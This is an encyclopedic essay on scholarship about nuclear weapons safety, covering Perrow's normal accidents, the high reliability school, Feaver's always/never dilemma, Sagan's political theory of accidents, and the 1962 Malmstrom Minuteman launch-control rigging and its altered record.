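# Self-interested operators and organizational politics in studies of nuclear weapons safety

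## Accident theories and the command of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons safety means preventing accidental nuclear explosions, releases of radioactive material from damaged weapons, and unauthorized launches. Engineers have worked on it since the 1940s. Political scientists joined them in earnest around 1990, focusing more on the organizations that store, guard and would fire the weapons than on the weapons themselves. Peter Feaver, of Duke University, studies how civilian leaders control the armed forces that hold the weapons. Scott Sagan examined accidents and near-misses (events that could have led to an accident but did not) in the American nuclear force in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He built the book around an existing debate between scholars who held that certain technologies will eventually have serious accidents however they are managed and scholars who had found organizations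 that seemed to avoid them.

### Perrow and the normal accident

According to IEEE Spectrum, the sociologist Charles Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His thinking about it grew into the book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which sorts technologies by two properties.

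A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. This tends to happen where components sit close together or share a supply, and where instruments show the state of the machinery only indirectly. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack for correction. Steps have to follow a fixed order, nobody can pause the process to think, and the only backups are those the designers built in.

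A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article he wrote after the book, Perrow gives the example of a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple. When it fails, the water goes downstream at once, but everyone understands what has happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can take back a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow puts nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in the same corner of his chart.

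Perrow argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He starts from the premise that any part of a system can fail, including the design, the procedures and the people. Designers know this, so they add alarms, buffers and backups. In a complex system, though, two or more small failures will occasionally combine in a way that no designer foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what it is. Perrow called the result a normal accident, or system accident. Such accidents may be very rare, but they are "normal" because the possibility is inherent in the system. More effort will make them less likely but cannot rule them out.

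Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case. According to *Book Review*, a set of course notes on his book, a leak of perhaps a cup of water probably triggered a false signal that stopped two pumps in the cooling system. Emergency pumps started, but valves left shut after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A control panel light indicated that it had closed, because the light responded to the command to close, not to the valve's position. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds. Over the next 140 minutes, about a third of the coolant drained away while the operators, following standard procedure, cut back the emergency water that would have replaced it. More than half of the core melted. Perrow points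 out that the staff could easily have handled any one of the four failures alone, and that three of them had happened before.

Perrow concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, scale them back sharply, or rebuild them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He doubted that better management could make them safe, partly because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of control, and he saw no clear way to have both. A tightly coupled system needs control from the center, since only the top levels see the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But when the system is also complex, the operators nearest the trouble need authority to act, since only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

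Some safety engineers think Perrow was too quick to call accidents "inevitable". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his account of the two properties but argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding backups. Redundancy adds complexity, but other remedies reduce it, such as replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one or cutting the links between subsystems. This is a fair objection to the word "inevitable", though Perrow's own advice to simplify and loosen systems is similar. Such redesigns also help only where someone is willing to accept the loss of speed or output.

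For nuclear weapons, a more important feature of the theory is that its core does not depend on bad motives. A system accident can happen even when decent people follow their training, and in its pure form, Perrow writes, "no one did anything seriously wrong". He thought most real disasters were less innocent. He classed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes by designers, managers and workers, and he thought that pressure to produce and investigations by people with a stake in the findings kept such accidents coming.

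### The high reliability school

In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, observed that some organizations ran hazardous and complicated technology every day and hardly ever had a serious failure, which fitted badly with all this. The group's founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine pilot; Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training; and Karlene Roberts, who taught organizational behavior. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts that La Porte, like Perrow, had taken part in the inquiry into Three Mile Island. The group studied the federal air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations on two Navy aircraft carriers. Later they added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. They called these places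 high reliability organizations, and Roberts proposed a rough test: an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically on tens of thousands of occasions and did not.

The school attributes the safety record to four conditions. Leaders give safety the same priority as performance, and people throughout the organization agree with that priority. Important tasks have redundancy. A shared culture lets people low in the hierarchy make decisions on their own when events move fast. The organization works hard to learn from near-misses as well as accidents.

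*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier flight deck on which even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Nobody punishes him if he is wrong. This is one answer to Perrow's dilemma of central and local control, since the crew sets aside the ship's steep formal hierarchy when the pace picks up. The crew also relies on redundancy. To stop a landing aircraft, they must set four engines for its weight and speed, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had handled 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that had led to the loss of an aircraft. The crew turned over almost completely about every forty months, and the researchers came to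 see the ship as one enormous school.

Rochlin and colleagues also looked for self-interest and found less than they expected. Officers of the same rank compete for ratings, but each gains when the whole unit does well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. A footnote adds that people on board thought politics a minor factor below captain but that it begins to enter at higher ranks, and decisions about nuclear forces involve many people above captain.

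Dulac and colleagues object that the high-reliability school picked the wrong sites to refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors with few links between them, so the system is loosely coupled by design. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. On this reading, Perrow's own theory would predict that these sites are safe. The critics' second argument, that a peacetime carrier has no conflict of goals because its whole purpose is to get aircraft up and down safely, is weaker. Rochlin and colleagues watched officers bargain every day over flying time, maintenance and weapons loading. They also followed one carrier whose preparation for deployment was cut by two weeks to save money, which visibly raised the risks for the crew.

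This research also has a problem of method, which Roberts concedes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Most of the studies choose organizations that already look reliable. They can describe what these organizations have in common, but they cannot establish that those features cause the good record, because unreliable organizations may have them too.

### How American nuclear command worked

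The formal American chain of command for nuclear weapons is short. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that only the president can authorize their use, and that officers must then transmit the order and carry it out. During the Cold War, much of the nuclear force belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that ran the bombers and land-based long-range missiles. The Navy ran the missile submarines.

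SAC's controllers worked in an underground post at Offutt Air Force Base, near Omaha, Nebraska, with a "Gold Phone" to Washington. From February 1961 SAC also kept a command post in the air, in case a Soviet strike destroyed the one underground. Burr (2010), a historian at the National Security Archive, writes that bomber and missile crews had to authenticate an order, which means confirming that it was genuine, and then act jointly, so that no one person could start a war. Under a rule called positive control, bombers on alert turned back unless they received an explicit message to go on.

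The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, was responsible for warning of an attack. According to the lecture slides *Fail Safe*, it was based in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, from 1967 to 2006. Radars scanned for incoming missiles, and a separate network of sensors would have detected nuclear explosions on American soil.

Civilian laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and a third, Sandia, engineered most of the remaining parts, including the safety devices. During the first decades of the Cold War, the laboratories worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency whose leaders sometimes disagreed with the Strategic Air Command (SAC). In 1958, SAC wanted to test an airborne alert, which would keep armed bombers in the air around the clock. Burr reports that the commission's John McCone wanted to confine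 the flights to a single base in Maine, so that if a bomber crashed there and its weapons' conventional explosives scattered radioactive material, only one place would be contaminated.

The Air Force presented a simplified version of this arrangement in *SAC Command Post*, a film it made in 1963 and 1964, apparently to counter novels and movies about unauthorized nuclear war, but never showed to the public. Burr notes that the film left out that President Eisenhower had secretly authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, and that bomber crews had some capacity to use their weapons without an order. One former pilot recalled that the B-52 had no electronic lock to prevent this, so prevention depended entirely on the crew's integrity.

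A Soviet land-based missile took about half an hour to reach the United States, and a submarine-launched missile could take much less. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show how the United States built the ability to launch its own missiles on warning, before the attack arrived, and how officials wrote that option into war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. In Perrow's terms, the system's many sensors, command posts and crews can interact in unplanned ways, and people have only minutes to sort out a mistake.

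### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders wanted this system to ensure that the weapons would always work when the president properly ordered their use, and would never go off or be used in any other circumstances. Feaver named this the always/never dilemma.

In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Feaver (2017) explains why nuclear weapons must "always" work when needed and "never" detonate unintentionally. The case for "always" rests on deterrence. If an enemy believed that a clever or massive first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong incentive to strike first and early in a crisis. The forces therefore have to be able to respond even after a devastating attack, and a safety feature that might stop a weapon from working when needed could itself make war more likely. The case for "never" rests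 on the size of the harm. Even one unintended detonation would be a catastrophe, and it might set off an escalation that threatened civilization. This concern led to warheads with sensors that block detonation unless the weapon has gone through the physical sequence of a real delivery, and to permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

This is a dilemma because measures for one half can damage the other. If the president gives lower commanders the authority to fire, an enemy can no longer disarm the country by killing the president, but a confused or disobedient officer can do more harm. A lock reduces that danger but adds a way for the weapon to fail in war. Feaver sees no permanent solution, only a balance that leaders must keep adjusting. Sagan wrote more bluntly that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible", in a passage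 that *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces.

### When the people inside have aims of their own

Neither accident theory began with people whose aims differed from their organization's. Perrow's operators followed their training. The sailors on the carriers argued about means, but they all wanted the aircraft to land safely. Nuclear organizations, however, are full of parochial interests, which are the aims of a unit or a person, such as budget, autonomy or career, that can differ from those of the whole organization. Sagan later treated these interests as a cause of accidents in their own right. They need not be shameful, or even conscious. An officer who has spent twenty years with bombers may sincerely believe that policies favoring bombers are good for the country.

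Nuclear weapons are a hard test of how such interests affect safety, because the stakes are extremely high and everyone involved knows it. Even so, these interests could plausibly weaken safety a great deal. A second inspector adds protection only if he reports what he finds. An organization learns from a near-miss only if somebody writes it down. A crew is unlikely to use its permission to stop work if its rating falls whenever work stops. An organization could therefore meet all four of the high reliability school's conditions on paper and still lose much of the benefit of each.

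To judge whether that happens, one has to distinguish kinds of conduct that can look identical from outside. Suppose a missile maintenance crew skips a step on a safety checklist. The crew may have misread the page, which is an honest error. They may have skipped the step knowingly because the missile had to be back on alert by midnight and they believed the country's defense depended on it, which is a violation for the sake of the mission. Or they may have skipped it knowingly because finishing late would have hurt their squadron's inspection score or their own chances of promotion, which is a violation for private or unit advantage.

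These failures need different remedies. Clearer checklists and better training help prevent people from misreading a page, but they don't stop people from breaking rules for the sake of an inspection score. Stricter rules can produce more violations by people trying to serve the mission. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control": the tighter the restrictions from above, the stronger the incentive for people below to find work-arounds, which their superiors may not know about or fully understand. He calls such work-arounds understandable, and an officer facing the "always" half of the dilemma might consider them his duty. To address violations for personal or unit advantage, a commander has to change what the unit gains from them or send in inspectors who answer to someone else.

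Motives are often mixed. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that a ship is unready until the situation is already dangerous. A captain who holds back that admission may be thinking of the fleet's needs or his next posting, quite possibly both, and his readiness report will be the same whatever his motive.

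## Scott Sagan's political theory of accidents and the replies to it

Sagan's theory looks at people's positions in an organization, so it does not require knowing their motives, which a captain's readiness report, for example, would not reveal. In *The Limits of Safety* and a 1994 article, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", he argues that people in different parts of a large organization face different incentives whatever their character, and that these differences help cause accidents and then hinder learning from them. Sagan summarizes the theory in his chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz.

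### From conflicting goals to accidents

Sagan starts with two ideas from the study of organizations. The first, bounded rationality, is that a large organization cannot work out the best response to every situation, so its members rely on routines and tend to accept the first option that is good enough. This often leads to goal displacement, in which people focus on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of its purpose. The second idea is that an organization has conflicting goals, and its members settle the conflicts through politics. Sagan describes organizations as "groups of self-interested and competitive subunits and actors". In the armed forces, weapon crews often want different things from their commanders, as do field units from headquarters.

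Sagan gives an example from the mid-1950s, when SAC planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The habit came from the Second World War, when the Air Force did not have to worry about air strikes on its long-range bomber bases. Air Force rules also made SAC crowd each base's facilities together to save on pipelines, utilities and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out that this left the bombers exposed to a surprise attack. SAC officers resisted the study because they feared it would lead to wider interference in their operations and embarrass the Air Force before Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts went around SAC and briefed senior Air Force leaders directly. Presumably no SAC officer wanted to lose the bombers on the ground, but the officers were defending their command's independence,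 and this kept the bombers vulnerable.

Sagan cites such conflicts to challenge each of the four conditions that the high reliability school credits for safety. He doubts that an organization will agree on how much priority to give safety, since some leaders may rank it highly while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their next promotion. He thinks these competing priorities help explain why anyone builds complex, tightly coupled systems.

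Sagan is just as doubtful about redundancy. Besides adding complexity, a backup can introduce a common-mode failure, a single cause that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Organizations often keep adding backups anyway, and Sagan offers two reasons that have little to do with safety. After an accident, leaders need to appear to be acting, and a new backup system can bring people, money and autonomy to the unit that runs it.

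The school also counts on organizations to learn from their mistakes, but Sagan describes a "politics of blame", a contest over who is responsible for a failure. Senior people have good reason to blame an accident on an operator, because doing so clears them and firing an operator usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet about incidents whenever they can. If an accident is too big to hide, the most powerful people involved often get to decide what lesson is drawn from it, according to a passage of the 1994 article reproduced in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013).

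A shared culture is supposed to let leaders trust people far down the hierarchy. Sagan thinks the intense socialization behind it can also make members protective of the organization's reputation and contemptuous of outsiders and internal critics, sometimes to the point of a cover-up.

The claim about reporting is the most persuasive part of this, since it assumes only that operators expect punishment and would rather avoid it. An organization could also change whether it punishes them. On the Navy's carriers, for example, nobody punished a sailor who stopped flight operations by mistake. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that a junior sailor has the authority only to stop operations, such as by calling off a landing, which in peacetime is safe and sacrifices little. A missile crew has no comparable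 option. Taking a missile off alert to check a fault makes it safer but also unavailable, which is a failure under the "always" half of Feaver's dilemma.

### Power in Perrow's own work

Perrow had already written about some of this in *Normal Accidents*. In a passage that Dekker and Nyce quote, he observes that formal investigations usually begin by assuming that the operator failed, and that serious inquiry ends if investigators can attribute the accident to the operator. Finding the design faulty would mean enormous costs for shutdowns and refitting, and finding management at fault would threaten the people in charge. Blaming the operators, he writes, "preserves the system, with some soporific injunctions about better training".

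Perrow also had a broader account of power. *Organizing America*, his book on the rise of American corporations, describes an economy in which businesses concentrate wealth and leave the rest of society to pay for their pollution and accidents. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) connects this to his view that powerful industries "capture" the agencies meant to regulate them. Sagan quotes Perrow as saying that conflict comes from the way organizations are set up and has little to do with the individuals in them. For example, sales and production departments quarrel in every firm, whoever works there.

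Perrow had already discussed power, so Sagan's contribution was more specific. In these passages of Perrow's, power belongs mostly to managers and industries, and the people who suffer from it are workers and the public. Sagan put more weight on conflict between parts of the same organization, such as one command and another, or a field unit and its headquarters. He also gave the operators interests of their own. They expect the blame that Perrow's operators receive after an accident, and they hide things beforehand. Sagan used these conflicts to explain why people build such systems and why they learn so little when something goes wrong, which complexity and coupling do not explain. He left Perrow's account of the accident itself largely unchanged.

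Perrow seems to have welcomed the addition, since he titled his 1994 review of the book "The Limits of Safety: The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents". But he kept his own explanation as well. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a review of research on safety culture, quotes the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, where he still attributed accidents to the intrinsic character of complex, coupled systems. In 2009, he commented on an attempt to reconcile his theory with the high reliability school's. According to the rejoinder, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009), he suggested that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents, and repeated that normal accidents would happen whether or not an organization followed high reliability practices.

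Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that writers who bring interest groups and power into Perrow's theory are replacing it rather than expanding it. He is right about some accidents. If a supervisor disables an alarm to meet a production target and people die, complexity and coupling add nothing to the explanation, and the same thing could happen in a coal mine. But Sagan's theory is most useful when interests and complexity make each other worse. When a unit hides its faults, for example, everyone else understands the system less well than they think, so the next unusual combination of failures is more likely to baffle them.

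### The exchange of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* devoted a special issue to the dispute in 1994. Todd La Porte contributed "A Strawman Speaks Up". Bourrier reports that La Porte denied that his group's work competed with Perrow's and suggested that it could count as a follow-up. Perrow, in his review in the same issue, did not describe the relationship that way. He also questioned whether the Berkeley researchers had stayed objective after spending so much time with the people they studied.

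Bourrier credits Sagan with launching the controversy, since he was the first to present the two bodies of work as opposed on crucial points and to call one optimistic and the other pessimistic. But she doubts that he invented the disagreement. The Berkeley researchers had argued with Perrow in their papers from the start, and in 1988 Karlene Roberts had remarked, rather provocatively, that Perrow looked at organizations from an engineer's point of view.

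Some of the disagreement probably comes from the two sides' methods. Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group observed routine operations at sea. An observer on board sees how often people catch small mistakes, but depends on the goodwill of his hosts and is unlikely to witness a rare disaster. A historian in the archives finds the alarming incidents but not the thousands of uneventful shifts around them. The archives may also understate how serious the incidents were, since, if Sagan is right, some of the worst never reached the files.

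La Porte and Gene Rochlin also published a rejoinder in 1994. Silbey lists it among the works in which the high reliability school changed its criteria. In its early versions, she writes, the school stressed eliminating all error, a single-minded focus on safety and the absence of trial-and-error learning. Later versions valued learning from failures and allowed for goals other than safety and for pressure from regulators and the public. She considers this a weakness, because a theory that changes its criteria when a supposedly reliable organization fails is hard to test. Sagan's criticism cannot fully explain the change, however, since one of the later works she cites dates from 1991.

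If the school accepts that reliable organizations pursue several goals, it is much closer to Sagan than the labels suggest. The two sides still disagree about whether a well-designed organization can keep conflicts over those goals from damaging safety. Bourrier's fieldwork suggests that design makes some difference. She studied five civil nuclear plants and found that workers at some often departed informally from the rules, while workers at others seldom did. She attributes the difference to how the plants were organized. That fits Sagan's view that conduct follows from people's positions, but it is also encouraging, because managers can change how they organize a plant.

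### The engineers' objections to both schools

Leveson and colleagues think the debate kept returning to the same arguments because neither side defined its terms well. They note that Perrow's chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, which should have many accidents. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which is lower on the chart, has always been dangerous. Perrow could answer that he was predicting only system accidents, and that a mine can kill many people in simple ways. But Leveson and colleagues also quote a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he may have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from how often they had accidents. If so, the match between his categories and the accident record proves little, and Sagan relies on the same categories.

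One objection to the high reliability school is that reliability and safety are different properties. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. When the Mars Polar Lander's legs unfolded during its descent in 1999, they produced a stray signal, as expected. The software, working as designed, treated the signal as evidence of landing and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed even though every part met its specification.

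The distinction between reliability and safety is especially important for nuclear weapons because it matches the two halves of the always/never dilemma. A missile force that launches promptly on every valid order is reliable, but its record in launch drills doesn't show whether it might also launch on a false alarm. Officers who are rightly proud of meeting the "always" requirement can therefore mistake that success for evidence that they have met the "never" requirement too.

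Leveson and colleagues would have engineers and managers treat safety as continuous control over the whole system, weighing how much risk is acceptable against the system's other goals. This is sensible advice, but it depends on who does the weighing and whether they have honest information. Silbey criticizes Leveson's related work as overconfident about an organization's ability to gather credible information about itself. Sagan's argument about withheld reports explains why that confidence may be misplaced. The engineers do not deny that interests matter, and Dulac and colleagues write that beliefs about what gets people promoted may lead employees to act against safety or their organization's interests.

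### What a near-miss is evidence of

Sagan treated American nuclear weapons as a hard test for the theory he favored, since the country had never had an accidental detonation and its military was professional and under strong civilian control. If he found serious problems there, he could expect worse in other countries. He used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain classified records, and examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bomber crash in Greenland in 1968 and the nuclear alert of October 1973. In each case he checked whether the factors named by the two theories were present and had affected safety. He found many more close calls than outsiders had known about.

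Leveson and colleagues call Sagan's collection of near-accidents masterful, but say it can be read in two ways. A believer in normal accidents will conclude that the country was very lucky, while a believer in high reliability will conclude that the defenses were robust because none of the incidents ended in disaster. Sagan had already recognized this problem, describing a catch-22 in using near-accidents as evidence.

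Sixty years without an accidental detonation make a very high risk unlikely, but they are compatible with a risk that almost anyone would find intolerable. Suppose the chance of a detonation was the same every year and each year was independent. If that chance was 1 percent, the probability of getting through sixty years without a detonation would be about 55 percent. If it was 5 percent, the probability would still be nearly 1 in 20.

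Learning more from a near-miss requires knowing how many safeguards were still working when the trouble stopped, and whether the one that stopped it was there for that purpose. Silbey's account of Sagan's findings shows how easily a reader can overlook these details. She writes that only chance prevented a nuclear detonation in these episodes. Yet she also reports, quoting Sagan, that the designers of the bombs in the Greenland crash had prepared them to withstand the heat and shock, and that this feature worked. Engineering therefore prevented a detonation there, at least in part. In other incidents, somebody's unplanned decision or the weather may have prevented a disaster, and those incidents support Sagan's reading much better.

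When a safeguard keeps an incident from becoming an accident, that is good news about the safeguard. But if the officers involved conceal the incident, the organization loses the chance to learn how close it came to an accident, however robust the weapon was. Sagan's political argument therefore has firmer support than his estimate of the danger, because an altered record is direct evidence of a motive to hide something, while a close call is only indirect evidence of how likely a disaster was.

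### What would count against Sagan

The theory's forecast that accidents will eventually happen is almost impossible to refute, because Sagan gives no date or rate. The idea of parochial interest is also loose. He writes that a military command may defend its power, size, autonomy or "organizational essence", which is roughly its members' idea of what it is for, and these interests can favor opposite policies. Sagan reports that in the early 1950s senior Navy officers were reluctant to pursue missile submarines, which would have given the Navy a larger part in nuclear war, because they feared for the budgets of their traditional programs. Even the submariners had little enthusiasm, since they thought submarines existed to sink ships with torpedoes. Parochial interest explains this reluctance convincingly, but it would also have explained the Navy lobbying hard for the missiles. Anyone testing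 the theory has to say in advance which interest they expect to prevail.

The separate steps are easier to test. If units expect blame, they should report fewer incidents than outside inspectors or automatic recorders detect, and the gap should be widest where a report could end a career. If units reported nearly everything even in those cases, Sagan would be wrong about the politics of blame. His theory would also be in doubt if commands regularly gave up backup systems that brought them money and staff, or if they adopted costly safety measures before outsiders pressed them to. Refuting him would take a consistent pattern across many units, because he claims only that such interests are common and powerful.

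Dekker and Nyce offer a rival to Sagan's explanation of blame. They suggest that investigators may settle on operators simply because a cause is easier to demonstrate the closer it is to the accident in time and space, so operators could be blamed even when nobody is protecting himself. One could test this by comparing inquiries by people who have something to lose with inquiries into similar accidents by people who do not. If both groups blamed operators equally often, Sagan's explanation would look unnecessary.

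Dekker and Nyce also describe a case that supports Sagan. During inquiries into two crashes of Boeing 737s, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The fault was actually in the units that controlled the rudder. The repair was very expensive, and no more crashes of that kind occurred after it. A preference for nearby causes would not explain why the people who insisted on pilot error worked for the company that would have to fix the aircraft.

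### How later safety research has treated power

Sagan wanted researchers to consider politics at all times, but much of the field did not. Silbey found that references to "safety culture" in popular and academic writing more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and that the literature promoting it hardly ever mentioned power, group interests or conflict. She argues that discussions of culture tend to end up focusing on the attitudes of individual workers, often those with the least authority.

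One of her examples is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In a clear case of goal displacement, the company had judged safety largely by individual injury rates, which were improving, and wrongly concluded that it was also controlling the dangers in the design and management of its plants. BP's own inquiry named worker fatigue as a root cause, and an independent panel traced that fatigue to a management policy of meeting production needs with routine overtime instead of hiring more staff.

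Dekker and Nyce agree with Sagan that safety research has neglected power, but think his conception of it is too narrow. Sagan treats power mostly as something people possess and use to protect themselves. Dekker and Nyce want researchers to also look at how ordinary procedures distribute it. For example, many hospitals have adopted a "just culture", a set of rules for deciding whether a mistake was an honest error or reckless conduct. Managers apply these seemingly neutral rules, and in surveys physicians rate their hospital's system as fairer than nurses do. This extends Sagan's point about reporting, because a nurse who distrusts the procedure has a reason not to report mistakes even if no manager means her harm.

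The debate has lasted. In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) describes comparisons of normal accident theory with its rivals as traditional in the field, and turns to the sociology of science and technology for something those comparisons leave out.

Silbey is more hopeful about the effects of conflict than Sagan usually is. She suggests that competing interests and rival centers of power can make technology safer, because people who do not share a group's interests are more likely to question its assumptions. Sagan's own history gives her some support. SAC changed its basing plans because RAND's analysts kept pressing the issue, and the Navy's missile submarines went ahead after their supporters inside the service won the backing of an outside civilian committee.

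## The Malmstrom launch officers and the altered record, 1962

Sagan's clearest example of people hiding a violation comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The Air Force was still installing its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and SAC now wanted them ready at once.

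### Two crews in one control center

Engineers had designed the Minuteman to launch only on commands from two separate underground control centers, each with a crew of two officers. When the crisis began, the wing at Malmstrom had ten missiles in place but only one finished center. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*, by the wing's historian (Hallsell, 2021), recounts that General Thomas Power, the SAC commander, told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. Andrus's men fitted part of a second set of launch controls into the one center so that two crews could turn four keys there at the same time. The first missile went on alert on 27 October, and all ten were ready five days later.

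A launch still took four people, but they were now in the same room. This arrangement offers less protection than two separate centers against a crew that panics or misreads an order, because with separate centers the other crew has to reach the same conclusion on its own.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan describes the same episode as a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. He writes that the officers "jerry-rigged" the missiles, giving themselves the ability to launch immediately and independently. They needed no code from higher authority, because locks requiring one were not introduced until 1977, according to Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer. Sagan adds that during an investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from learning what the officers had done.

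Power wanted missiles he could count on in a war that might start within days. Andrus wanted to deliver them and was proud that he did. He later said that he had been in SAC long enough to believe there was no weapon system "that professional airmen could not outsmart". He also admitted that he and his men had been nervous, because being 99 percent sure of avoiding an accidental launch was not good enough when a mistake could start a world war. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone at Malmstrom wanted to start a war on his own authority. The rigging looks mainly like a violation for the sake of the mission, though a colonel who told Power it could not be done would presumably have hurt his own standing.

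The evidence was altered after the crisis, when a false record did nothing to defend the country. It protected whoever might have faced punishment, and it may also have protected the missile's reputation. According to Blair, the Air Force was asserting in 1962 that Minuteman safety was perfect, although the crews' manual warned that one kind of malfunction would leave the protection against accidental launch "seriously degraded". The stakes for the program were also high. Hallsell writes that the Minuteman's success in the crisis helped persuade the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, to authorize a force of 1,000.

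Power's instruction complicates Sagan's statement that the officers gave themselves this ability. Hallsell (2022) writes in a shorter account, *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, that Power "ordered" Andrus to find a way to launch, at a time when nobody was entirely sure the new system would work. An order like that specifies the result and leaves the method to the subordinate, who may then take the blame for it. The order also makes it harder to identify the deceived "higher authorities". They may have been at SAC headquarters, which could have known that the missiles were ready without knowing how the wing had made them ready. Or they may have been above SAC, in which case Power's own staff also had something to hide. Sagan's theory fits either case, but the remedies differ because inspectors from SAC would help only if SAC was being deceived.

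### How well the sources agree

There is good evidence that the rigging took place. Sagan, who considers it a dangerous violation, and Hallsell, who treats it as a feat of improvisation, both describe it, and Hallsell says plainly that the wing bypassed the weapon's safety procedures. The Air Force has not always been so open. An earlier account from the base's history office, Wright's *Malmstrom remembers Cuban missile crisis* (2003), describes maintenance crews working at a "frenzied pace" but leaves out the improvised controls. Retired missile officers give a similar account in Simpson and Hillebrand's *The ICBM Force in the Early 1960s* (2001), a series of recollections that credits the hard work of the wing and its contractors.

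The claim that evidence was altered comes from Sagan. The journalist Connor reported it in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* shortly before Sagan's book appeared, but he took it from a conference talk by Sagan, so his article is not independent support. Hallsell, Wright and the retired officers don't mention an investigation or a false record, but they don't dispute Sagan's claim either. Their silence is hard to interpret, because the wing's own files would look clean whether the concealment worked or never happened. The claim is credible, since Sagan worked from government records and had no obvious reason to invent it, but it is less secure than the claim about the rigging.

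The accounts also disagree about how dangerous the arrangement was. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, a list drawn largely from Sagan's book, says the wing was short of armed guards and so stored the launch equipment and codes together at the silo, where a single operator could have launched an armed missile. This is hard to reconcile with the four keys. According to Hallsell, SAC also had the silo lids closed, locked and disconnected, so that a missile launched by accident would have exploded in its silo, and a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the lid before any deliberate launch. If crews kept to this throughout the crisis, "immediately" overstates how quickly the officers could have launched. The accounts also differ on when the first missile went on alert. Hallsell gives 27 October, Simpson and Hillebrand the 26th, and Wright apparently the 24th.

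### The test launch at Vandenberg

On 26 October, while Andrus's men were working on their missiles, SAC launched a long-range missile over the Pacific from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The missile was unarmed, and the test had been scheduled before the crisis. But Vandenberg was also a wartime launch site, and SAC had just put nuclear warheads on the other nine test missiles there. If Soviet intelligence had learned about the warheads and then detected a launch from the same base, it might have mistaken the test for the start of an attack.

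Sagan rejects some people's claim that the launch was a deliberate provocation. "This was mindlessness," he told the reporter Bowlus in *How Vandenberg Became a 'One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists'*. He found that nobody in Washington knew about the launch, and that apparently nobody at SAC had considered how it might look from Moscow. The test was on the schedule, so the crew carried it out. It is unknown whether the Soviets noticed. The secondary accounts are careless here too. Phillips calls the missile a Titan, while Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's book as calling it an Atlas.

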